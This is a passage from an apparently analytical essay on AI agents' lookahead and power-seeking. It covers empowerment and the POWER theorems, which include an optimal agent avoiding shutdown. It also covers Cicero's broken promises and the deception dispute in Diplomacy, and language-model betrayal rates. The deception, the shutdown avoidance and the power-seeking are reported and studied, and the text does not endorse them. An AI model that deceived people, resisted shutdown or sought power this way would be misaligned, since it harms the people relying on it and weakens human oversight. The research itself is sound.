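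Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers in layer 10 for the square where the player's *next* move would end, after the opponent's reply. This reduced the log odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the immediate move ends, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

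They also found a component that carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. Blocking this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier to read the destination of the future move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of classifier on an untrained network.

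These results are strong evidence that the network uses future moves in some difficult positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary play, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require lookahead. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves and found signs of look-ahead to both, though the evidence weakened with distance. In 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. But Cruz acknowledges that the tests can't settle whether the network is truly planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

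Stronger play doesn't necessarily mean longer internal lookahead. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2,500, the computation behind forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) shifted 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer deeper into the eight-layer network. But the computation behind blunders also shifted deeper, and the shift was not clearly larger for checkmate-in-three puzzles than for checkmate-in-one puzzles.

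The distinction between searching and not searching is therefore less clear than it looks from a program's code. A network that reaches a strong position without explicit search may still have represented that position, or the moves leading to it, beforehand. An observer would have to examine the network's internal computation to rule this out.

Internal lookahead is also less reliable than explicit search, because a network can find the right move and then fail to play it. Sandmann and colleagues read out the move that each layer of the same Leela network would have chosen, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. The internal lookahead still worked in these puzzles, and the log odds again fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of cases when they blocked the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found. But in 68 percent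 of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers give too much weight to safety. They adjusted the network's internal numbers to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. With the same kind of adjustment on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Safe play is usually sensible, so the network probably learned a preference for it in training that happens to be wrong in these positions.

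Explicit search corrects nearly all of these mistakes. In 97 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, the network's value output gave a better score to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose, so looking one step ahead and comparing the two scores would have been enough to prefer the correct move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the full search used in Leela's training, the correct move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles.

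A newer Leela network has a similar weakness. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which White can checkmate in one move. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. When they removed one of White's pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7 percent. They traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defending White's position. A one-step search would have found the checkmate, because the game ends on that move.

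## Agents that move toward positions with more options

Shannon's chess formula included mobility as one of several terms. Some researchers have built agents that score a position only by how much influence the agent would have from there. The usual measure of this influence is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open.

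### Counting reachable states

An agent's n-step empowerment in a state s is the maximum information that its next n actions can carry about its state n steps later:

empowerment(s) = max over p of I(A; S′).

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state after the last action, and p is a probability distribution over possible sequences. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′.

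If every action has a certain result, knowing the sequence removes all the uncertainty about the final state. The information is then greatest when every reachable state is equally likely, so the formula becomes

empowerment(s) = log₂(number of states reachable in n steps).

On an open street grid, the woman with the errands can finish at any of 16 corners after three moves, so her three-step empowerment is 4 bits. At the closed end of a long lane, outside the vet's, she can finish in only four places (a move into a wall leaves her where she is), so it is 2 bits. Empowerment depends only on where she can go, not on where she needs to be, so both values stay the same if her dog is ill and she needs the vet.

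When chance plays a part, a wide range of possible results doesn't guarantee high empowerment. If a storm blew her to a random corner whatever she did, her empowerment would be zero because her actions would carry no information about where she ended up.

The maximum covers everything the agent could do, which may be quite different from what it does. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that an empowerment-driven agent does not follow the action probabilities that achieve the maximum. The agent uses the maximum value only to score positions.

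The original definition of empowerment is also open-loop, meaning it assumes the agent chooses its actions in advance, which can understate the agent's control. Suppose an agent can push a lever left or right to open either a red room or a blue one, and a coin toss decides which direction opens which room. The agent can see the coin before it moves the lever, but at the end it senses only the color of the room. If it chose a direction before seeing the coin, both rooms would be equally likely whatever it chose, so its empowerment would be zero. If it looks at the coin first, it can choose which room to enter, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

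Salge and colleagues expected this difference to be small in most settings. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version that considers the whole path as well as the final state and is never lower than the open-loop version.

### What a five-step horizon can find

Klyubin and colleagues first calculated empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, and the horizon was five steps. Salge and colleagues report values from 3.46 bits in the worst cell to 5.52 bits in the best, which correspond to 11 and about 46 reachable cells. In an open field, the agent could reach 61 cells.

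Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the other cells in the maze. An agent that always stepped to the neighboring cell with the highest empowerment would therefore tend to move toward central positions until it reached a local peak, even though its calculation never covered the whole maze.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes an agent that works this way in an arena with several rooms. The agent searches one step ahead, calculates the five-step empowerment of each cell it could move to, and moves to the cell with the highest value, choosing at random if there is a tie. The paper uses five steps so that the agent can take other rooms into account without making the calculation too long. In the middle of a room, the agent has nine actions, so five steps allow up to 59,049 sequences. In total,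 it looks six steps ahead, one through the search and five through the value estimate.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can move and sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the center of an open grid and again used a horizon of five steps. When the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was higher near the box, because the agent could change the box's position as well as its own. When the box was fixed, empowerment was lower nearby, because the box blocked some of the agent's moves. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same in every cell.

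A horizon can be too short or too long. With one step, an agent in the middle of a small locked room gets the same score as one in an open field. With 100 steps, an agent in the maze could reach any of the 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell would score about 6.6 bits and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no position is better for them than any other.

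In a later study of the box world, Anthony and colleagues noted that the link between nearby options and a central position fails when the box is beyond the agent's horizon. Salge and colleagues suggest that the link may hold only in a world that follows similar rules throughout, and say that nobody has worked out in general when it holds.

These agents come close to drift. The maze agent has no plan to reach the center, because its search does not include the center until the agent is nearby. The regular structure of the maze makes up for this lack of foresight. However, the agent chooses every step for the options it brings, and its score for those options is itself a measure of strength.

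Other agents can change which positions are strong. Capdepuy and colleagues simulated agents on a grid that each sensed only how many others were in each direction. An agent alone in empty space had nothing to sense, and one in a dense crowd couldn't move. When the agents were evolved to maximize their own empowerment, they formed structured groups that gave them both variety in what they sensed and room to move. In some other settings, one agent could increase its empowerment only by reducing another's.

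In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a similar principle for physical systems, called causal entropic forces, which push a system toward states that leave more future paths open. Salge and colleagues describe the idea as a simpler "proto-empowerment" that is less specific and does not refer to an agent with a boundary of its own. They also question its physical basis. They say the principle would emerge from physics if someone could derive the maximum entropy production principle from thermodynamics, but that attempts to do so had failed. Simulating such a force can therefore show its effects, but it isn't evidence that physical systems follow it.

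### Power as average value over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores how much an agent discounts the future. For example, suppose a hub has three spokes and every spoke leads back to the hub. From the hub, an agent can be in any of three places after one step but only one place after two, so its empowerment alternates between 1.58 bits and zero as the horizon grows. Turner and colleagues also describe two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path.

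They propose a measure called POWER, which is the average optimal value of a state over many possible goals. Let α be the discount factor, R a reward function drawn from some distribution of goals, and V_R(s) the optimal value of state s when the goal is R. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − α)/α × average over R of [ V_R(s) − R(s) ].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor (1 − α)/α converts the discounted total into an average per step, so a state from which the agent could always collect a reward of 1 has a POWER of 1.

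POWER removes the fixed horizon but requires a choice of which goals to consider and how to weight them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to this distribution. If the only possible goal were to be switched off, being switched off would have the highest POWER. They also say that researchers could repair empowerment by counting whole paths, as the closed-loop version does, although that version still requires a fixed path length.

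### One exit or three

Suppose a room has one exit and a hall has three. Each exit is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, independent of the others, and the agent can go through only one. The expected value of the best exit is 1/2 in the room and 3/4 in the hall. The exits are equally likely to be the best, so the hall contains the best of the four with probability 3/4.

An agent standing between the two doors looks one step ahead and scores each place by the expected value of its best exit. It enters the hall without having chosen an exit or planned to use one. An agent that maximized empowerment would also enter the hall, but if the exits were one-way, it would stay there because leaving would reduce its options.

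Distance can reverse the choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, a hall that is k steps farther away than the room is worth 0.9ᵏ × 3/4:

- At k = 3 this is 0.547, so the agent still goes to the hall.
- At k = 4 it is 0.492, so the agent takes the room.

An agent with a one-step lookahead can't see a hall that far away, so it makes the right choice only if its score for the first stretch of corridor already accounts for the hall. If it scored each place by counting the exits visible there, the corridor would score zero and the agent would enter the room.

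### What Turner and colleagues prove

The main theorem of Turner and colleagues extends this counting argument to more complicated environments. The agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final state or endlessly repeated cycle it ends up in matters. The theorem assumes that one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. It also assumes that the two sets share no states with the other outcomes that could be optimal.

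Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to reassign its rewards among the states favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. In the example, four different exit values can be assigned in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best exit is in the hall.

The result applies to shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes available. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes average reward therefore avoids the ghost, even if the reward is unrelated to the game's usual score.

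The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. "Most" also means most ways of reassigning rewards to states, with each counted equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose.

A separate result covers agents that discount the future, but it requires a closer match between the futures that follow each action. With a discount factor of 0, an agent considers only its next reward. If two actions each lead to a single next state, and rewards come independently from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to prefer either action, however many options follow. An agent therefore tends to keep options open only if it gives some weight to later rewards, through its search or its value estimate.

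Even an optimal agent doesn't always move toward the state with more POWER. In one example, an agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or northeast to one with 2/3. The northern state leads to three final states, and the northeastern state leads to two of those. Going north is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour unless the best final state is the one that can't be reached from the northeast.

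### Whether an agent's estimate tracks power

Some positions in an environment are valuable for many goals, but an agent's value estimate may not reflect this. A short-horizon agent can act only on the estimate it has.

An agent trained on a single goal that always lay beyond the room's exit would rate the room highly without averaging over all goals. AlphaZero, which trained only to win, doesn't average over goals either. An estimate seems more likely to track power if its training covered many goals, or if the agent often had to choose a position before learning its task. Training might also cause a separate problem, in which the agent treats high-scoring positions as goals in themselves.

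The agent also needs the skill to use its options. If it can't tell a good exit from a bad one, it gets 1/2 on average from the hall, the same as from the room.

Turner and colleagues give a more extreme case. On the left, half of a huge number of actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. If rewards are random between 0 and 1 and the agent values only where it ends up, the left has a POWER of 2/3 and the right 3/4. But an agent that has never found the two rare actions can expect an average reward of only 1/2 on the right, so the left is the stronger position for that agent. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces optimal value with what the agent's own policies would achieve.

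### Many positions have no ranking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much we can infer from power about an agent whose goals are completely unknown. He describes each position by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it offers. His "random agent" maximizes the expected value of a randomly generated utility function. The distribution that generates this function treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of values, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

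Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another and proves what a random agent would do when choosing between the two.

| Relation | X is more powerful when | Random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and more | X is more likely |
| Interiority | X extends Y's set of lotteries in every direction | X is almost certain |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and more, after some outcomes swap places | X is at least as likely |
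| Permuted interiority | X extends Y's set in every direction, after some outcomes swap places | X is more likely |

Survival is an example of inclusion if a surviving agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Money and computing power can come close to interiority because they help with almost any goal. Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely fit either relation, since most actions rule out an option that another action would have left open. The hall is more powerful than the room by permuted inclusion, which guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the hall as the room. The figure of 3/4 also depends on the fact that no two exits have the same value.

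Many pairs of positions fit none of the four relations, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could fix this. His example has two positions and four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each.

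One position lets an agent rule out one of four outcomes, and another lets it make one of them more likely. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless has an expected value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless has an expected value of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Easily satisfied agents therefore prefer the power to prevent an outcome, and demanding agents prefer the power to bring one about. Predicting which position a random agent would choose requires knowing more about how its goals arise.

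Power is a better predictor of an agent's choices when the agent has a chance at absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer would rank any other position higher. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and its current prospects are worth 0.6. It would accept up to a 40 percent risk of the worst outcome if it would otherwise gain absolute power. If its prospects were worth 0.95, it would accept only a 5 percent risk. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the argument.

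His proofs also assume that the agent will keep maximizing expected utility after it reaches the new position, and that it values the position on that basis. A short-horizon agent meets this condition only if its value estimate ranks positions in nearly the same order as that valuation would. Some philosophers also dispute the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

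Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured a version of empowerment in agents that read text and choose actions such as clicking a link. Their "effective empowerment" is the information that an agent's actions carry about a later state, averaged over the states it visits. It measures the control an agent actually exercises rather than the maximum it could exercise, which is what the original definition measures. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, so there is no fixed horizon.

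To estimate this, Song and colleagues trained neural networks to pick out the true later observation from a batch of alternatives, once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The estimate is based on how much the action helps. In two text-based puzzles where they could also calculate the answer directly, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put everything in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.)

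Song and colleagues then compared empowerment with task reward for four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on simulated websites. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.94 on three types of site, but there was no clear relationship on shopping tasks. They suggest that shopping tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site type, the correlation was only 0.39. On customer-service tasks it was 0.71, across six combinations of model and task type. With so few data points, either pooled correlation could be due to chance. Both were still higher than the correlations for simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited.

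Some of the mismatches came from agents that had influence but used it badly. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated site for external websites in 40 percent of its runs, which increased its measured empowerment without helping it finish the task. On retail customer-service tasks, where every model did poorly, the smaller ones had higher empowerment scores because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Song and colleagues also point out that having more options isn't always better, since one good job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

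They also looked for moments when an agent gained access to more of its environment. They changed a shop-administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before starting its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without that memory, it failed in all 20 runs. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 runs even with the memory.

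Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits per run, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment can't.) The measure was therefore higher for a step that gave the agent much more control, even though the step itself earned no reward. This doesn't show that GPT-4o sought that control for its own sake, since it had to log in to complete its task. Song and colleagues also caution that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power.

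## Cicero, a Diplomacy player that replans every turn

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European country on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. A player can keep one army or fleet for each center they hold, so capturing centers lets them build more units and use those to capture more. Before each turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, but no agreement is binding. They then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can attack a neighboring region or support another unit's attack, including an ally's. If both sides have equal support, neither moves, so players usually need allies to make progress.

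*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program Meta built to play the full game, including negotiation.

### One turn of lookahead

During each turn, Cicero goes through four steps:

1. Predict everyone's orders. A neural network trained on human games takes in the board and Cicero's conversations, and gives a probability to each of about 35 candidate sets of orders per player.
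2. Adjust those predictions for self-interest, because people tend to prefer orders that help them.
3. Choose the orders that do best against the adjusted predictions.
4. Write messages that fit those orders. A language model receives the moves Cicero intends to make, along with moves it would like the other player to make, and turns them into ordinary English.

Cicero recomputes its intended orders whenever it sends or receives a message. When the negotiation period ends, it submits the latest orders and plans again from the new position.

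The second step uses the formula

probability of orders a ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability from the human-imitation network, Q(a) is the player's expected final score after those orders, and λ sets how strongly the prediction sticks to human habit. Suppose the network gives England a 20 percent chance of attacking, and an attack would raise England's expected score by 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a complete victory. With λ = 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 22 percent. With λ = 0.03 it rises to 40 percent. Cicero uses a range of values for λ, since it can't know how calculating each opponent is, and repeats the adjustment many times as the players' predicted orders affect each other.

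Cicero computes the expected scores by looking only one turn ahead. In the paper's supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the planner simulates the current turn once and then applies a value estimate, which predicts each player's final score from the resulting position. The value estimate was learned through self-play, like AlphaZero's, but with a penalty for straying too far from human play. With 35 candidates for each of seven players, a single turn has about 64 billion combinations, so the planner works from samples.

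Cicero's messages can still refer to later turns. A network that imitates human players fills in the later moves so that the conversation makes sense, but the planner doesn't search for good ones.

Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its value estimate didn't take dialogue as an input either, so if Cicero cultivated an ally for later, that was not a result of its planning. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), makes the stronger claim that the program can deduce that it will need a certain player's support later in the game and craft a strategy to win that player over.

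### Results against human players

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, against 82 opponents who did not know that one of the players was a program. Games stopped at the end of the game year 1908, after at most 16 rounds of negotiation and orders. Each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centers, so a player with twice as many centers as another scored four times as much.

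Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

In Meta's simulated games, Cicero averaged 32.0 percent against six copies of a program that only imitated human players, where an equal share would be 14.3 percent. When Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the networks from self-play with a value estimate trained only on human games, the average fell to 25.8 percent, coincidentally the same as the league result. The imitation program, which did no planning, averaged 4.5 percent against six copies of Cicero. These results suggest that one turn of search was already strong with a rougher estimate, and that self-play improved it further.

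Self-play can also lead to positions that people tend to avoid. Diplodocus, a related Meta program, plays a version of the game without negotiation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, observed Diplodocus playing Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. He also observed it moving into an Austrian home center early in one game, which human players would often treat as an act of war.

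It is less clear how much Cicero gained from talking. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, with only some copies able to send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. The 0.2 figure probably understates the value of talking to people, because messages have little effect on how Cicero plays. In Meta's simulations, silent programs did poorly against the human-imitation agents, even with excellent tactics.

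Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games between Cicero and human players. Cicero won nearly all of them but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans.

### Promises that don't survive the next turn

Cicero can make a promise that matches its intentions and break it a turn later, without having planned to deceive anyone. In an invented example, Cicero is playing France, and both France and England have fleets near the English Channel. In spring, Cicero's expected final score is 20 percent if it stays out of the Channel and 17 percent if it attacks, because England is ready to defend. Cicero tells England that it will stay out, and it does. England expects the peace to last and sends its fleet north.

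In fall, London is empty. Cicero's expected score is now 26 percent if it attacks and 21 percent if it keeps the peace. The new search starts from this position. It uses the earlier conversation only to predict what players are likely to do and to give a small bonus to orders that fit it.

The size of that bonus is public. When Cicero picks its own orders, it maximizes

expected score + 0.003 × ln τ(a).

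If the attack looks 100 times less likely than peace given what Cicero has said, the penalty is 0.003 × ln 100, or about 1.4 percentage points. The attack gains five points, so Cicero attacks.

This is opportunism in the sense used here. Cicero's promise helped create the opening, because England would otherwise have kept its fleet at home, but none of Cicero's searches had accounted for that effect. England would have experienced the same thing if Cicero had laid a trap.

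A player can also break a promise within a single turn. Suppose Germany tells England that it will move to Sweden, then learns that France is about to attack and moves to Denmark instead, without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who give this example, count it as a broken commitment and as deception, even if Germany meant no harm, because England may have acted on the agreement. Cicero is prone to breaking promises this way because a message from one player can change its orders after it has described them to another.

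### The dispute over deception

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) collects cases from Cicero's games. In one, Cicero was playing Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia. When the player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then turn on Austria. This is consistent with Cicero dropping the agreement when its predictions changed. But the reply came from a language model trained to produce plausible messages, so it is weak evidence of what the planner had computed.

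Another case is harder to explain this way. Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

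The order of the messages is evidence against a simple lapse. But Cicero's intentions could change more than once during a negotiation, and its language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted its planned orders. In a small test, the filter for such contradictions caught only 65 percent of them. We can't tell from the transcript alone which explanation is right.

Part of Cicero's design could also favor misleading messages, even if Cicero had no plan to deceive. In sensitive situations, the program generated eight candidate messages, estimated how the recipient would respond to each, and discarded the three that were worst for its intended orders. Bakhtin and colleagues added this filter to stop Cicero from revealing its plans to an enemy. If Cicero intended to attack England, the filter would tend to discard messages that warned England and keep those that made England feel safe.

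Meta said Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues also quote Mike Lewis, one of its developers, saying it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Bakhtin and colleagues based Cicero's messages on the orders it intended to play that turn, and they say this maximized its honesty. They also used a network to label each training message with the moves it implied, and removed the 5 percent of turns that looked most deceptive from that network's data.

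The two sides partly use different standards. Meta's method is meant to make a message true when Cicero sends it. Park and colleagues say that a commitment is honest only if the agent also keeps it. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions. A program that plans only one turn ahead could meet this definition if it regularly makes promises, benefits when people rely on them, and then breaks them.

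Park and colleagues show that this happened, but their selected transcripts don't show how often. Their description of Cicero as an "expert liar" is hard to reconcile with the later finding that it deceived less than human players did. In their most memorable example, which has little to do with strategy, Cicero told a player after a ten-minute outage that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner only planned moves on the board, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that the language model tended to invent details about a personal life because human players often chat about theirs.

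### Language models without special training

Newer programs play Diplomacy with general-purpose language models and no separate planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues gave each model a text description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary. Unlike Cicero's planner, these players could use the diary to carry a plan from one turn to the next. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a smaller model. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, narrowly ahead of Kimi-K2.

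Duffy and colleagues measured betrayal by tracking the promises that four models made in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in the negotiations, and another checked whether the model's next orders kept them. Average betrayal rates ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2, and varied widely with the type of promise.

| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
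|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think this pattern suggests that the models understand strategic cost, because they break the promises that would restrict them most. But incompetence could explain much of the pattern. Joining an attack or supporting a unit requires a correct order, while staying neutral often only requires leaving someone alone. The game engine rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders in the main tests, and support orders were often invalid. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. They agreed only 84 percent of the time in a check on 50 messages. Non-aggression promises give better evidence of opportunism, since breaking one usually takes a deliberate move, and Kimi-K2 broke about half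 of its non-aggression promises. The models also betrayed their immediate neighbors more often, where there was more to gain.

The check covered only the orders that immediately followed a promise, so it provides little evidence about promises that a model meant to keep but abandoned in a later turn. Duffy and colleagues also credit the models with sophisticated betrayal timing and long-term planning, but a betrayal rate doesn't show whether a model planned a betrayal or took a sudden opportunity.

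Staying on good terms with other players may worsen an agent's results. Without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points. With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's friendly relationships made it less likely to take territory from allies, though they did not test this directly.

Instructions had a larger effect. With a basic prompt, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France. It won 9 of 10 when the prompt's writers told it that holding still never wins and asked it to list the centers it would capture, which means much of its drive to expand came from them.

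Other researchers have used Cicero's value estimate to protect players by flagging proposals that are likely to be deceptive (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025).

### Opponents who resist, on a fixed map

In Diplomacy, the other six players can join forces against whoever is ahead. Duffy and colleagues found that other players' opinion of a model typically fell as its military grew. Cicero replanned every turn and still reached strong positions against people, often with their help, because the rules give every player a reason to support someone else's attack.

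Cicero's search never contained a route from three supply centers to twelve. But its value estimate predicted the final score, which depended on centers, so gaining territory was part of its objective from the start. Cicero is therefore a poor example of drift, even though its lookahead was short.

Diplomacy's rules also fix what counts as power. The 34 supply centers are in the same places in every game, and each supports one unit. Cicero's networks learned from more than 125,000 human games on that map, as well as from self-play. In a less orderly setting, an agent would have to learn which resources matter while other people changed the rules.

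## Language-model agents that act one step at a time

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its decisions. Suppose one has to fix a bug in a program. It usually works in a loop:

1. The software gives the model its instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning.
3. The model chooses one action, such as opening a file or running a test.
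4. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and starts again.

This is a closed-loop agent, but it is harder to say how far it looks ahead. It might pick an action without simulating anything. It might also write "reproduce the bug, find the cause, fix it, run all the tests" in its first round of reasoning, and that plan would stay in the record, where the model could read it 50 actions later.

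### Three places for a value estimate

Unlike AlphaZero's network, a language model normally has no output that scores positions, so its foresight has to come from somewhere else.

Information about later rewards could be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. If attempts that include running the tests succeed more often, the model will tend to run the tests, even if it never writes down why. Its preference for that action then carries information about a reward that comes much later.

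The model could also look ahead in its written reasoning. If it writes that deleting a file now would leave nothing to compare the new version with, it has simulated a step and judged the result in words.

Finally, a programmer can run the model inside a search program that simulates what would follow each of several candidate actions and scores the results.

### Traps in a graph

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the third option is necessary for long tasks. Their theory depends on the assumption that language models doing ordinary step-by-step reasoning follow a greedy policy, meaning that the agent scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score.

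Their main tests use knowledge graphs, which are networks where each point is a person, place or thing and each link is a relation such as "directed by" or "born in". To find where the director of a film was born, an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another to the birthplace. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so it could not fail for lack of information.

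The agents all used the same model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, and differed only in how they chose links. The single-step agent took the link with the best score. Beam search kept the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far. The lookahead agent simulated two steps from each link before choosing.

Wang and colleagues also identified "myopic traps" at the first step. A trap is a link that scores well immediately but makes the answer unreachable or much farther away, even though a better link is available. The single-step agent chose a trap 56 percent of the time. Beam search did so 72 percent of the time, because adding up local scores made the attractive links look even better. With two steps of lookahead, the rate fell to 24 percent.

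Early mistakes were also hard to undo. After its first wrong step, the single-step agent reached the answer only 5 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the lookahead agent. The differences in performance disappeared when the researchers forced every agent to start with a correct link. All the agents failed when forced into a trap, but this result is less informative, since some links count as traps because the answer can't be reached from them.

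### Three propositions

The paper's first proposition is that a greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose an agent scores the left door 0.6 and the right door 0.4. Someone who knows these scores can put nothing behind the left door and a reward of M behind the right one. The agent goes left and gets zero, however large M is.

The second proposition extends this to beam search. If the agent keeps the best B paths, the designer adds B + 1 empty doors that all score higher than the good one. The agent discards the good door at the first step and never sees what was behind it.

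According to the third proposition, one step of lookahead is enough to find the reward in such an environment. The agent simulates going through each door, sees M behind the right one and chooses it. The proof counts the reward from the action after the door, so this report counts the lookahead as two steps.

All three proofs are correct for the worst case, but the worst case is a very demanding standard. Wang and colleagues state that they don't assume the score reflects later reward. They fix the score first and then build an environment in which choosing by that score fails. Training instead keeps the environment fixed and adjusts the score to fit it. If the score for each door were its optimal value, the greedy agent would go right.

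The paper's appendix shows that lookahead has the same weakness. An agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, and counts everything beyond k as zero, can fall short of the best possible total by at least

R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

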